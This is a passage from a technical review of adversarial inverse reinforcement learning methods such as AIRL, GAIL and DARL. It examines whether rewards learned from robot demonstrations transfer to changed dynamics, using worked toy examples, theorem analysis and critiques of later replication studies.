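NEAR was about as good as AMP with plenty of walking and running data, but clearly worse with only one clip. NEAR has to model the distribution of expert motion, which is difficult with so little data, while AMP only has to separate that motion from the policy's. On a measure of smoothness, NEAR was closer to the expert than AMP on four of the six motions.

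NEAR also became unpredictable after about 40 million training steps, probably because it switches between noise levels. After a switch, the more precise reward function can suddenly give low rewards to movements that the previous one rewarded. Keeping one noise level throughout avoids this and worked as well for walking and running, but it raised the error on the crane pose from 0.94 to 1.38.

Score-matching motion priors (SMP) also use a frozen model. As *ExpertGen* (2026) explains, the method first trains a diffusion model to remove noise from short sequences of expert actions. During reinforcement learning, it adds noise to the policy's actions, and the model predicts that noise. A small error means the actions resemble the expert's, so the policy receives a high reward. *ExpertGen* describes this reward as reusable and stationary, and combines it with a separate task reward.

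A frozen reward can't adapt as the policy changes. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (Zou, Liu et al., 2026) uses no discriminator but updates its reward before every policy update. It fits the reward along paths from the policy's current motion to the expert's. At points a quarter and halfway along these paths, this reward estimated changes in score more accurately than a fixed alternative did, and it took 29% less time to fit offline.

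In their tests, the reward also generalised better beyond the motion it was fitted to than simpler versions did. That should help with reuse, but because the reward is refitted as the policy changes, its final version may still depend on the last policy. Training a new policy on it would test this.

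## The original claim that rewards transfer to changed dynamics

A frozen reward can train new policies well in the source environment but still fail when the dynamics change. Buffers and policy resets don't address this, because the reward may be exactly right for the old dynamics. To solve it, Fu and colleagues proposed a reward that depends only on the state. They supported the proposal with a theorem and tested it on small random tasks, a maze, and a simulated robot.

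### A reward that depends on the old dynamics

An example task has three states, A, G and L. In A, the agent can choose "right", which leads to G, or "left", which leads to L. From L it can only go back to A. Once in G, it stays there forever and receives a reward of 1 per step. The other states give no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

Being in G is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and L is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Going left from A and acting optimally afterwards gives 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The advantage in A is therefore 0 for right and 7.29 − 9 = −1.71 for left. G and L each have only one move, and its advantage is 0.

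Suppose a discriminator has learned exactly this advantage as a function of state and action. In the source environment, a new policy trained with this advantage as its reward goes right and reaches G. If the effects of the two actions are swapped, so that right leads to L and left leads to G, the frozen reward still gives 0 for right and −1.71 for left. The optimal policy under this reward therefore goes right, comes back from L, goes right again, and never reaches G.

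The table gives the discounted return from A in the swapped environment under three frozen rewards.

| Frozen reward | Go left, to G | Always go right, to L and back | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, from state and action | −1.71 | 0 | right |
| Advantage, from state and actual next state | 0 | −9 | left |
| 1 in G and 0 elsewhere | 9 | 0 | left |

The state-only reward still leads to G because it doesn't depend on which action took the agent there. The middle row also works, because it attaches the −1.71 to the move from A to L instead of to the action "left", though its values are the same as in the first row. Potential shaping makes both returns in that row 9 lower than under the true reward, so their ranking doesn't change. Shaping changes which choice is best here only when it is attached to an action whose effect has changed.

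These figures assume that the expert always takes the best action. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the expert would go left about 17% of the time. A policy retrained with the same bonus, using the expert's log-probabilities as the reward, would keep those percentages after the swap and so reach G by chance. Its true return from A would average about 4.7, compared with 8.7 for a policy trained on the true reward with that bonus.

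### Why the demonstrations don't settle the matter

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which rewards fit an expert that has an entropy bonus of weight λ. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the expert's policy πE is optimal for the reward

f(s,a) = λ log πE(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

and v is the value function of that reward. If λ is 1 and v is zero everywhere, f is the expert's log-probability, which is what AIRL's discriminator learns at its optimum. If v is the expert's real value function, f is the true reward. The expert's behaviour is the same in both cases, so it can't show which v is right.

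In a task with 16 states and four actions, a reward that depends on state and action has 64 numbers. The expert's policy provides only 48 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must sum to one, so it leaves 16 numbers in the reward undetermined, one for each state.

According to a lemma in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for every true reward, there is another that is indistinguishable from it in the training environment but can take any value at state-action pairs whose transitions have changed. In the three-state task, the swap changes the transitions for both actions in A, the only state where the agent has a choice.

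Demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics can resolve this ambiguity up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under different discount factors can do so too. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a weaker condition is enough if the reward only needs to generalise to new environments.

These results assume that the experts are exactly optimal for the learned reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example where two environments together meet the condition for determining the reward. But the experts are only approximately optimal for the learned reward, and that reward performs very poorly in a third environment.

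### AIRL's state-only reward

AIRL has demonstrations from only one environment, so Fu and colleagues restrict the form of the reward instead. They call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a set of dynamics, if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. That is why they split AIRL's learned function, so that h absorbs the shaping and g can transfer:

f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

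In the three-state task, the ideal g is 0 in A and L and 1 in G. The ideal h is the value function, which is 9 in A, 8.1 in L and 10 in G.

The theorem that g recovers the true reward r assumes a state-only true reward, deterministic dynamics and a discriminator at its optimum, where the policy matches the expert. Then f equals the expert's advantage:

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV*(s') − V*(s)

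Moving everything that depends on s to the left gives

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V*(s) = γ(V*(s') − h(s'))

The left side doesn't depend on the action the agent takes in s, so V* − h must have the same value in every state the agent can reach from s in one step. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach both from the same state in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Their decomposability condition requires that all states be linked under the dynamics. If it holds, V* − h is constant everywhere, and so is g − r.

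The three-state task doesn't meet the condition. G and L are linked because A leads to both, but no state leads to both A and some other state. As a result, a state-only reward of −10 in A, 9 in L and 1 in G fits the expert just as well as the true reward. It lowers every policy's return from A by 10, so it doesn't change which action is best.

This false reward still works when the actions are swapped, but it fails if the target environment lets the agent stay in L. Staying there gives a reward of 9 per step, while G gives only 1, so a new policy goes to L and never leaves. If the source environment had let the agent stay in A, all three states would have been linked, and how often the expert chose to stay would have ruled out the false reward.

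Gleave and Toyer give a more familiar example, a grid in which every move leads to a neighbouring cell. If the grid is coloured like a checkerboard, every move leads to a cell of the other colour, so all of a cell's successors have the same colour. Cells of different colours are therefore never linked, unless the agent can also stay where it is. Fu and colleagues say that all the environments in their experiments meet the condition. Gleave and Toyer couldn't determine whether standard tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator used in many robot benchmarks, meet it.

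### Limits of the theory

Fu and colleagues also state a more general theorem, without the condition that the dynamics are deterministic. If the dynamics are decomposable, the true reward is state-only, and a learned state-only reward makes the expert's policy optimal, then the learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics. In the proof, they again conclude that all states reachable from s must have the same potential. But when transitions are random, only the average potential after each action has to be the same.

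For example, the condition holds in a task with two states where every action leads to each state with probability one half, because the two states are linked. But the actions all have the same effect, so an expert with an entropy bonus chooses among them at random whatever the reward is. Every state-only reward fits this expert, and most of them would be wrong in an environment where actions matter. Gleave and Toyer state the theorem only for deterministic dynamics.

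Fu and colleagues also argue that a reward must be state-only to be disentangled for all dynamics. For rewards that depend on the state and action, the claim holds when the true reward is state-only. If all actions had the same effect, the correct policy would have no preference among them, so a reward that favoured one action would be wrong. But they state the result for rewards that can also depend on the next state, and there it is too strong. The middle row of the table is a counterexample, because potential shaping computed from the actual next state doesn't change the optimal policy under any dynamics.

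AIRL's f has this form when g is state-only, so in theory both f and g can transfer. Dropping h can still help in practice. If h contains the old value function, it penalises moves that used to lead away from the goal, including any detour the new environment requires. These penalties cancel out over a whole trajectory, but a learning algorithm may settle on a poor policy before it finds the detour.

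Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call decomposability "overly restrictive" and propose another condition for AIRL's state-only reward. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the optimal policy, and let I be the identity matrix. They claim that when γ is close to 1, the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if

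rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. They then show that very large random transition matrices meet this condition with high probability, and conclude that AIRL's poor transfer results come from the reinforcement learning algorithms used with it.

The claim appears to be wrong. In the three-state task, the optimal policy moves from A to G, from L to A, and from G to itself, so P − I has rank 2, as the condition requires. But the false reward that gives 9 in L is also consistent with the expert's behavior, and a similar one exists for any γ close to 1. The error is in the step of the proof that solves for the potential, which assumes that the learned and true rewards are equal when this is what the proof needs to establish. The condition also involves only the transitions under the expert's policy, even though the ambiguity depends on where the alternative actions would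 have led.

### Random tasks with 16 states

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated tasks with 16 states and four actions. The true reward was 1 for any action taken in one state and 0 elsewhere, and no episode began in the rewarded state. The tasks were small enough to compute the policy directly with soft value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value, including the entropy bonus.

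AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when its learned reward depended only on the state, but it learned a shaped reward when the reward also depended on the action. A transfer experiment on tasks of this kind again used value iteration to find the new policies.

Recovering the reward is plausible here, even though the theorem assumes deterministic transitions and these are random. A state-only reward has 16 unknown numbers, and the expert's policy provides 48 constraints. If the four actions have sufficiently different effects in each state, only the true reward and versions of it shifted by a constant satisfy every constraint. Real tasks may provide much less information, because actions often have similar effects.

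A more recent check gives similar results. econirl's *AIRL*, a page of software documentation, describes a synthetic task of the same size designed to meet the theorem's state-only condition. After 150 training rounds on 24,000 observations, the policy's action probabilities were very close to the expert's, and the normalised error in the reward was about 10%. The page also reports a very small loss when the transitions change, but this comes from running the old policy unchanged, which doesn't test whether the reward transfers.

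### A moving wall and a disabled robot

In the two larger experiments, Fu and colleagues tested reward transfer, using TRPO both for imitation and for retraining.

In the maze task, a point has to reach a goal on the other side of a wall. It must go round the wall on the left in the source environment and on the right in the target environment. The goal is in the same place in both, but a point that copies the expert's path in the target environment runs into the wall.

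The other task uses "ant", a simulated four-legged robot that learns to run forwards. In the target environment, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it needed a very different gait.

They also tested GAN-GCL, a related method whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Reward depends on | Maze | Disabled ant |
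|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL | state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL | state | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy transfer | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward closed about 98% of the performance gap between GAIL's transferred policy and a policy trained on the true reward. No other method consistently reached the goal. A plot of the learned reward showed little shaping.

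On the disabled ant, the same method produced a policy that turned the robot to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs. The original expert ran sideways, so this is good evidence that the reward contained more than the expert's movements. Neither the other learned rewards nor GAIL's policy made the robot move forwards.

The two versions of AIRL offer the most informative comparison, since both involved retraining and differed mainly in what the reward could depend on. When the reward could depend on the action, AIRL scored about the same as GAIL's transferred policy in the maze and only slightly better on the ant. Theory predicts something like this, because a new policy trained on an optimal, unrestricted f copies the expert's old action probabilities.

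We can learn much less about dynamics from the GAN-GCL results, because a reward that can't train a good policy under the old dynamics has little to transfer. GAN-GCL scored poorly whether or not its reward could depend on the action, but it also did poorly at ordinary imitation. On the unmodified ant in a separate benchmark, it scored 460.6, compared with 1,537.9 for the expert and 1,358.7 for GAIL.

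### How far the results support the claim

Fu and colleagues say that rewards learned under their state-only restriction "still produce optimal or near-optimal behavior" after transfer. This fairly describes the maze result but overstates the result on the disabled ant, where the score of 130.3 is only 41% of the 315.5 that TRPO achieved with the true reward. The new ant policy clearly learned to move forwards, and AIRL closed about half of the gap between GAIL's transferred policy and TRPO with the true reward.

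The table doesn't report how much the results varied between runs. An average of 130.3 could mean that all five policies crawled at a moderate speed, or that two ran well and three hardly moved. The difference matters to someone who has a single frozen reward and wants to know how likely it is to work.

Fu and colleagues also don't report retraining on the frozen rewards in the source environment for either the maze or the ant. Without that control, it's hard to say why the ant's score fell short. The state-only reward may still have contained some shaping, or it may have been policy dependent and unable to train a new policy fully even with four working legs. The same doubt applies to the failure of the state-action reward, although it performed similarly to policy transfer in the maze, which suggests that dynamics dependence was the main cause there.

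The state-only restriction can also lower performance before any transfer takes place. In the imitation benchmark, state-only AIRL scored 1,089.3 on the ant, compared with 1,238.6 for the version that included actions. The gap was much larger on HalfCheetah, where the scores were 891.9 and 1,839.8, possibly because the usual HalfCheetah reward penalizes large motor commands, which a state-only reward cannot represent directly. The maze's objective is easier to represent because it is to reach a place.

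The evidence about GAIL is weaker still. Fu and colleagues tested only the old GAIL policy in the changed environment, but they present the experiments as illustrating that GAIL's learned reward can't be used to retrain a policy there. A policy that has learned to go left round a wall will fail when the opening is on the right, regardless of what its discriminator learned.

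## Later attempts to repeat the transfer result

Later researchers have often reused Fu and colleagues' maze and disabled ant, so there is some evidence on whether the 2017 result can be repeated. If AIRL fails on either task, the result itself is in doubt, whereas a failure on a different task, such as running under stronger gravity, may mean only that the result applies less widely, particularly if the new task breaks the theorem's assumptions.

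*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) repeated both 2017 tasks with a version of AIRL that uses SAC instead of TRPO. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* repeated them with several combinations of algorithms and added three new tasks. Ni and colleagues compared f-IRL with AIRL on the disabled ant, and Luo and colleagues tested four robots under changed gravity.

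In the table, the algorithm before the arrow learned the reward, and the one after it trained the policy in the target environment. When a paper plots its scores, the table describes the result in words.

| Study | Task and change | Algorithms | Demonstrations | Seeds | AIRL rerun or copied | AIRL's result | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnob | Maze, opening moved | SAC → SAC | 50 | mean of 10 | rerun, modified | reached the goal, high variance | −7.33 |
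| Arnob | Ant, two legs disabled | SAC → SAC | 50 | mean of 10 | rerun, modified | failed | 1,089 |
| Ni and colleagues, main result | Ant, two legs disabled | SAC → SAC for f-IRL | 16 or 32 | not stated | copied | 130.3 | 315.5 |
| Ni and colleagues, appendix | Ant, two legs disabled | SAC → SAC for f-IRL | up to 50 | best seed for f-IRL | copied | 130.3 | 315.5 |
| *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Three pairs of mazes, two pairs of ants | PPO or SAC → PPO or SAC | 10,000 to 1 million steps | 5 | rerun | near the true reward with PPO → SAC, poor when SAC learned the reward | plotted |
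| Luo and colleagues | Four robots, gravity changed | PPO → PPO | 8 | at least 3 | rerun | failed | plotted |

When these papers name the algorithm they used to rerun AIRL, it is always SAC or PPO. The 2017 experiment used TRPO throughout, so none of the papers repeats it exactly.

### The maze and the ant with SAC

Arnob wanted one reward that worked for both imitation and transfer. In 2017, the version of AIRL that imitated best had a reward that depended on the action, and that version failed to transfer. SAC was attractive because it stores and reuses past experience, so it needs less interaction with the environment than TRPO.

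Arnob compared four set-ups, varying whether the reward g depended on the state alone or also on the action, and whether the policy trained on AIRL's usual output, f − log π, or directly on g. On the intact ant, training directly on a state-only g gave much better imitation than the other three set-ups, though the comparison used only one random seed. One likely reason is that SAC adds its own entropy bonus and the −log π in AIRL's output is another, so the bonus is counted twice unless the policy trains directly on g.

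Training on g alone creates a different mismatch. AIRL's discriminator suits an entropy weight of 1, but Arnob used 0.2 on the intact ant. In the earlier one-state task, the expert takes its favourite action 70% of the time, but a policy trained on log πE with a weight of 0.2 would take it 99.8% of the time, so a discriminator could easily tell the two apart. So even in theory, this training loop doesn't settle where the policy matches the expert and f equals log πE.

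The learned reward led the policy to the goal in the maze, but results varied a lot between runs. It failed on the disabled ant. Arnob suggests that the leg sizes of Fu and colleagues' ant may have made it easier for their policy to relearn. But Arnob took the ant from their paper, so its leg sizes can't easily explain why one method succeeded and the other failed.

A more likely factor is that Arnob continued training the old policy instead of starting a new one. A policy that already has a confident four-legged gait explores little, so it may never find a way to crawl, however good the reward is. Arnob noticed this lack of exploration and started some maze episodes from states that an expert had reached after up to 100 steps. This improved the scores and made them less variable, but it also gave the policy help that didn't come from the reward.

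Arnob also tried building the policy from several small networks, with another network that controlled how they were mixed. In the maze, results varied less with eight small networks, but retraining only the mixing network was not enough. The disabled ant still failed with this kind of policy.

### The copied scores in f-IRL's comparison

Ni and colleagues learned rewards from the intact ant and used SAC to train new policies on the disabled one. Their results look like an independent confirmation of the 2017 scores:

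| Method | Return on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| GAIL, policy transfer | −29.9 |
| AIRL | 130.3 |
| Maximum entropy | 145.5 |
| f-IRL, main result | 141.1 |
| f-IRL, best seed with up to 50 demonstrations | 232.5 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

Ni and colleagues state in an appendix that they took the AIRL and GAIL scores from Fu and colleagues. They also ran AIRL and could not match its published score, but they don't report their own. This counts as a failed replication, though it is hard to interpret without their score or settings. AIRL had already performed badly in their imitation experiments, where they had rewritten it to use SAC.

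The GAIL figure of −29.9 is a copying error. In the 2017 results, that is GAIL's score in the maze, and its score on the disabled ant is −58.8. Ni and colleagues don't give a source for the true-reward score of 315.5, but it is the same as TRPO's score in the 2017 results, and a new run with SAC would be very unlikely to match that to one decimal place.

That leaves only the maximum entropy and f-IRL scores as new evidence. In the main comparison, f-IRL did slightly worse than the maximum entropy baseline. The appendix replaces f-IRL's 141.1 with 232.5, leaves the other methods' scores unchanged, and concludes that f-IRL wins by a large margin. This comparison favors f-IRL because it had more demonstrations and the 232.5 comes from its best seed.

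The copied true-reward score of 315.5 also makes all the learned rewards look better than they should, because it came from TRPO, while f-IRL trained its new policies with SAC. In Arnob's experiments, SAC with the true reward scored 1,089 on the disabled ant, averaged over ten seeds. If the two set-ups are comparable, f-IRL's 141.1 is about 13% of SAC's true-reward score, compared with 45% of TRPO's. AIRL's 130.3 is also a much weaker solution to the task by this standard, although TRPO's score is still the right control for judging the reward in the 2017 experiment. The choice of algorithm matters much less in the maze, where SAC scored −7.33 and TRPO −8.45.

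These experiments give some support to state-only rewards. The f-IRL and maximum entropy rewards depend only on the state, and policies trained on them scored far above GAIL's transferred policy. Neither method needs AIRL's separate shaping function h. Ni and colleagues use Fu and colleagues' theorem to argue that f-IRL can recover the true reward up to a constant, so their argument depends on the theorem's assumptions.

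### Learning the reward with PPO and reusing it with SAC

AIRL needs a reinforcement learning algorithm twice: to train the imitating policy while the reward is being learned, and to train a new policy once the reward is frozen. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested PPO and SAC in both roles, which gives four combinations. It used five pairs of environments:

- The first pair was the 2017 maze and its rearranged version.
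- Two more pairs tested transfer to a more complicated maze, with rewards learned in two different source mazes.
- The fourth pair was the intact ant and the 2017 disabled ant.
- In the last pair, the target ant's legs were twice as long as the original's.

Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy, while those learned with PPO worked well with both algorithms on the 2017 maze. Across all five pairs, learning the reward with PPO and training the new policy with SAC worked best. Its scores over five seeds came close to those of SAC trained on the true reward.

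This is the best evidence that the 2017 result can be repeated, and it may improve on that result, since Fu and colleagues' ant reached only 41% of TRPO's score on the true reward. It may also explain why Arnob's attempt failed on the ant, because Arnob used SAC to learn the reward. The paper makes the same point about studies by Hoshino and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues (both 2022), in which SAC-based AIRL transferred poorly, and argues that such versions are unfair baselines.

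However, the paper's aim was to defend AIRL, so there was more incentive to tune its own combination carefully than the others. PPO did notably worse than SAC at training new policies on most of the pairs, even with rewards learned using PPO. Some rewards that look bad in other studies may therefore be good ones that the algorithm failed to optimise.

SAC did improve imitation on four simulated robots, where AIRL learned faster and got closer to the expert's return with SAC than with PPO. The paper's SAC version also updated the policy several times for each discriminator update, to stop the discriminator from overfitting. But SAC left a worse reward than PPO in the transfer tests, which contradicts the paper's suggestion at one point that if the policy is good, the reward must be good too.

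The paper also tested rewards frozen at different times. In the maze, it used five random checkpoints between 4 and 5 million environment steps, plus the final one. On the ant, it used five between 9 and 10 million steps, plus the final one. New policies did well on all of them, so the success didn't depend on one lucky checkpoint. However, these checkpoints all came from late in training, when the imitating policy was probably changing little.

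The ant's reward was still improving after 4 million steps, whereas Arnob's published procedure stops after 1 million. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because SAC needs fewer steps than PPO, but Arnob may have reused the ant's reward before it had finished improving.

### Why SAC might damage the reward

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* blames SAC's entropy bonus. Suppose the expert maximises the true reward r without a bonus, and AIRL with SAC finds a state-only reward r' for which the same policy is optimal with a bonus of weight α. The paper shows that

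r'(s) = r(s) + γE[u(s')] − u(s) + γαE[log π(a'|s')]

where u is some function of the state and π is the expert's policy. The u terms are potential shaping, and together they add only a constant if the task meets the decomposability condition. The last term remains. It lowers the reward of a state if the expert behaves randomly in the next one. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, a state loses 0.27 if the expert then chooses evenly among four actions. How randomly the expert behaves depends on the old dynamics, so this term could mislead a policy in a new environment.

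But the derivation depends on the expert and the learner having different objectives. If the expert also had an entropy bonus of weight α, the log π terms would cancel and leave only shaping. AIRL's theory assumes an expert with such a bonus. If there were a single best action in a finite set, an expert without the bonus would always take it, so log π would be zero and the extra term would vanish.

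The contrast with PPO is also doubtful. AIRL's usual reward is f − log π whichever algorithm optimises it, so PPO also trains with an entropy bonus of weight 1. SAC adds its own bonus of weight α, for a total of 1 + α. The two algorithms therefore differ in the size of the bonus, but the paper's argument requires PPO to have none.

The experimental result may be right even if this explanation is wrong. A later paper by Zhang and colleagues, which shares two authors with the first, explains the same pattern differently. PPO trains on fresh data from the current policy, while SAC also trains on data from earlier policies. They argue that SAC's use of older data makes reward learning less stable. Once the reward is frozen, reusing old data becomes an advantage because the new policy can be trained with less new data.

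An algorithm that reuses old data but has no entropy bonus could help separate these explanations. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tried one, TD3, but its gradients vanished during imitation. TD3 is also poorly suited to AIRL because its policy is deterministic and, as Arnob points out, AIRL's discriminator needs a policy that assigns probabilities to actions.

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds to AIRL a term based on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence its future states. According to *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the resulting rewards transferred to environments with a different structure or different dynamics. But the extra term changes what AIRL optimises, so this result doesn't show that ordinary AIRL would transfer equally well.

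### Four robots under changed gravity

Luo and colleagues learned rewards for Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, then trained new policies under altered gravity. For each experiment, they drew 20 gravity values at random between −18.0 and −5.3, then picked one of the 20 before each episode. Earth's gravity is −9.8 on this scale, so the range is from about half to almost twice normal.

Most of the imitating policies had done well in the source environment. State-only AIRL reached 92% of the expert's return on Ant, 108% on HalfCheetah and 98% on Hopper, though only 66% on Walker. Under changed gravity, new policies trained on DARL's reward did about as well as those trained on the true reward, and learned faster. The other methods' rewards failed to train a competent policy. Given the source results, poor imitation can't explain most of these failures.

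The table gives each reward's consistency, the share of policy updates on which the learned and true returns moved in the same direction. "GAIL with buffer" trains the discriminator on data from all earlier policies. The bottleneck column shows results for a method by Peng and colleagues that limits how much information about each state-action pair can pass through the discriminator.

| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state only | AIRL, state and action | GAIL | GAIL with buffer | Bottleneck |
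|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Walker | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

State-only AIRL averaged 0.51 across the four robots, about what guessing would give, and ordinary GAIL averaged 0.55. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Fu and colleagues' claim. Leaving the action out of AIRL's reward helped on Hopper and Walker, made little difference on Ant, and hurt on HalfCheetah.

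On Hopper and Walker, episodes end when the robot falls, so a reward can score well just by being positive at every step. This could partly explain the bottleneck method's score of 0.87 on Hopper. HalfCheetah episodes have a fixed length, so DARL's score of 0.92 there is stronger evidence of transfer.

AIRL failed here on a new task, which doesn't directly contradict the 2017 result. The standard true rewards for these robots penalise large motor commands, so they depend on the action, while the theorem about AIRL assumes a state-only true reward. Luo and colleagues also don't make clear which part of AIRL they froze. They say they derived each baseline's reward from the discriminator at convergence, which could mean g, f or the full output f − log π. If they froze the full output, the leftover −log π term would have put AIRL at a serious disadvantage.

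SAC can't be the cause here because Luo and colleagues learned the rewards with PPO. They also used PPO to train the new policies, which *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* advises against. But PPO learned well from DARL's reward in the same environments, so it could solve the tasks given a good enough reward.

Dynamics dependence probably isn't the whole explanation either. A policy retrained on an optimal f that depends on state and action should do about as well as the old policy run unchanged. A reward that can't train a competent policy at all was more likely policy dependent as well. GAIL's final reward had already failed to train expert-level policies under normal gravity.

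### Removing the dynamics from the discriminator's input

DARL's average over many discriminators addresses policy dependence. To reduce dynamics dependence, Luo and colleagues change what the discriminator can see. They try to remove the information that a discriminator would need to work out where an action leads, while still letting the reward depend on the action. The procedure is as follows:

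1. One network compresses the state into 64 numbers, and another compresses the action into 16. The discriminator sees only these 80 numbers, called z.
2. A third network, q, learns to predict the next state from z.
3. A penalty compares how much probability q gives to the real next state and to a next state taken at random from another step.
4. The two compressing networks train to lower this penalty as well as the discriminator's own loss.

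The state and action need separate networks because a single network could work out the next state before compressing its inputs.

The penalty is the average of log q for the real next states minus the average of log q for the random ones. When q is accurate enough, the penalty is an upper limit on the mutual information between z and the next state, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose there are two equally likely next states. If z determines which one follows, the mutual information is 0.69, and if q gives that state a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 1.10. If z contains no information about the next state, q gives each a probability of 0.5 and the penalty is zero.

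The penalty can't remove all information about the next state without damaging the reward. In the earlier three-state task, the true reward is 1 in G and 0 elsewhere, and G always leads back to G. Any z that identifies G therefore helps to predict the next state, at least if the data include some steps that end elsewhere. The same problem arises with robots, because a robot that is running fast will usually still be running fast a moment later. Removing all information about the next state would also remove the speed that the reward depends on.

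DARL therefore depends on η, the weight on the penalty. On HalfCheetah, setting η to zero produced a reward that worked under normal gravity, but a new policy trained on it under changed gravity learned nothing. This is good evidence that the penalty matters for transfer, since averaging the discriminators alone was not enough. Setting η too high removed useful information and hurt performance.

The best value of η seems to vary widely between robots. Luo and colleagues used 0.0003 for Hopper and Walker, 0.01 for HalfCheetah and 1.0 for Ant. This makes η hard to choose for anyone who has demonstrations but no true reward, because they can't measure true returns in the target environment.

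A harder test changed both gravity and the damping in the robots' joints. DARL still did well on three robots, but on Ant its new policies scored much lower than the old GAIL policy run unchanged. Luo and colleagues suggest that Ant's larger state and action spaces make it harder to separate the reward from the dynamics.

### Random actions and altered limbs

Sapora and colleagues tested whether their repaired rewards would transfer. They learned a reward with IRL++, then used it to train new policies in changed versions of Hopper, Walker and Ant, with or without EvIL's evolved shaping. Because their discriminators took only states as input, the reward could not include a bonus for an action whose effect later changed.

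In one test, the environment replaced the policy's chosen action with a random one 5% of the time, or about 50 times in an episode of 1,000 steps. Policies trained on IRL++'s reward did better than behavioural cloning, and the evolved shaping improved them further. The random actions are a fairly mild change, since the robot's body and the effect of each action stay the same. They mainly test whether a policy can recover from unfamiliar states, which behavioural cloning is known to do poorly.

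The other test changed the lengths of the robots' limbs and how far their joints could move. Sapora and colleagues sampled ten variants of each robot, many of them well outside the range in the demonstrations. Behavioural cloning did much worse than in the first test. IRL++ did better, and EvIL did best on all three robots.

The shaping result is useful because the evolutionary search never had access to the target environments. The shaping led to faster learning and higher final scores there, though shaping tuned in one environment could have slowed learning in another. Since shaping can't change which policy is best, the higher scores suggest that policies trained without it got stuck or ran out of training time.

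Sapora and colleagues did not include AIRL in these tests, so the results don't show how it would compare. Their policy-transfer baseline, behavioural cloning, is also easy to beat because it learns without interacting with any environment. A policy trained with GAIL, like the one Luo and colleagues transferred, would have been harder to beat.
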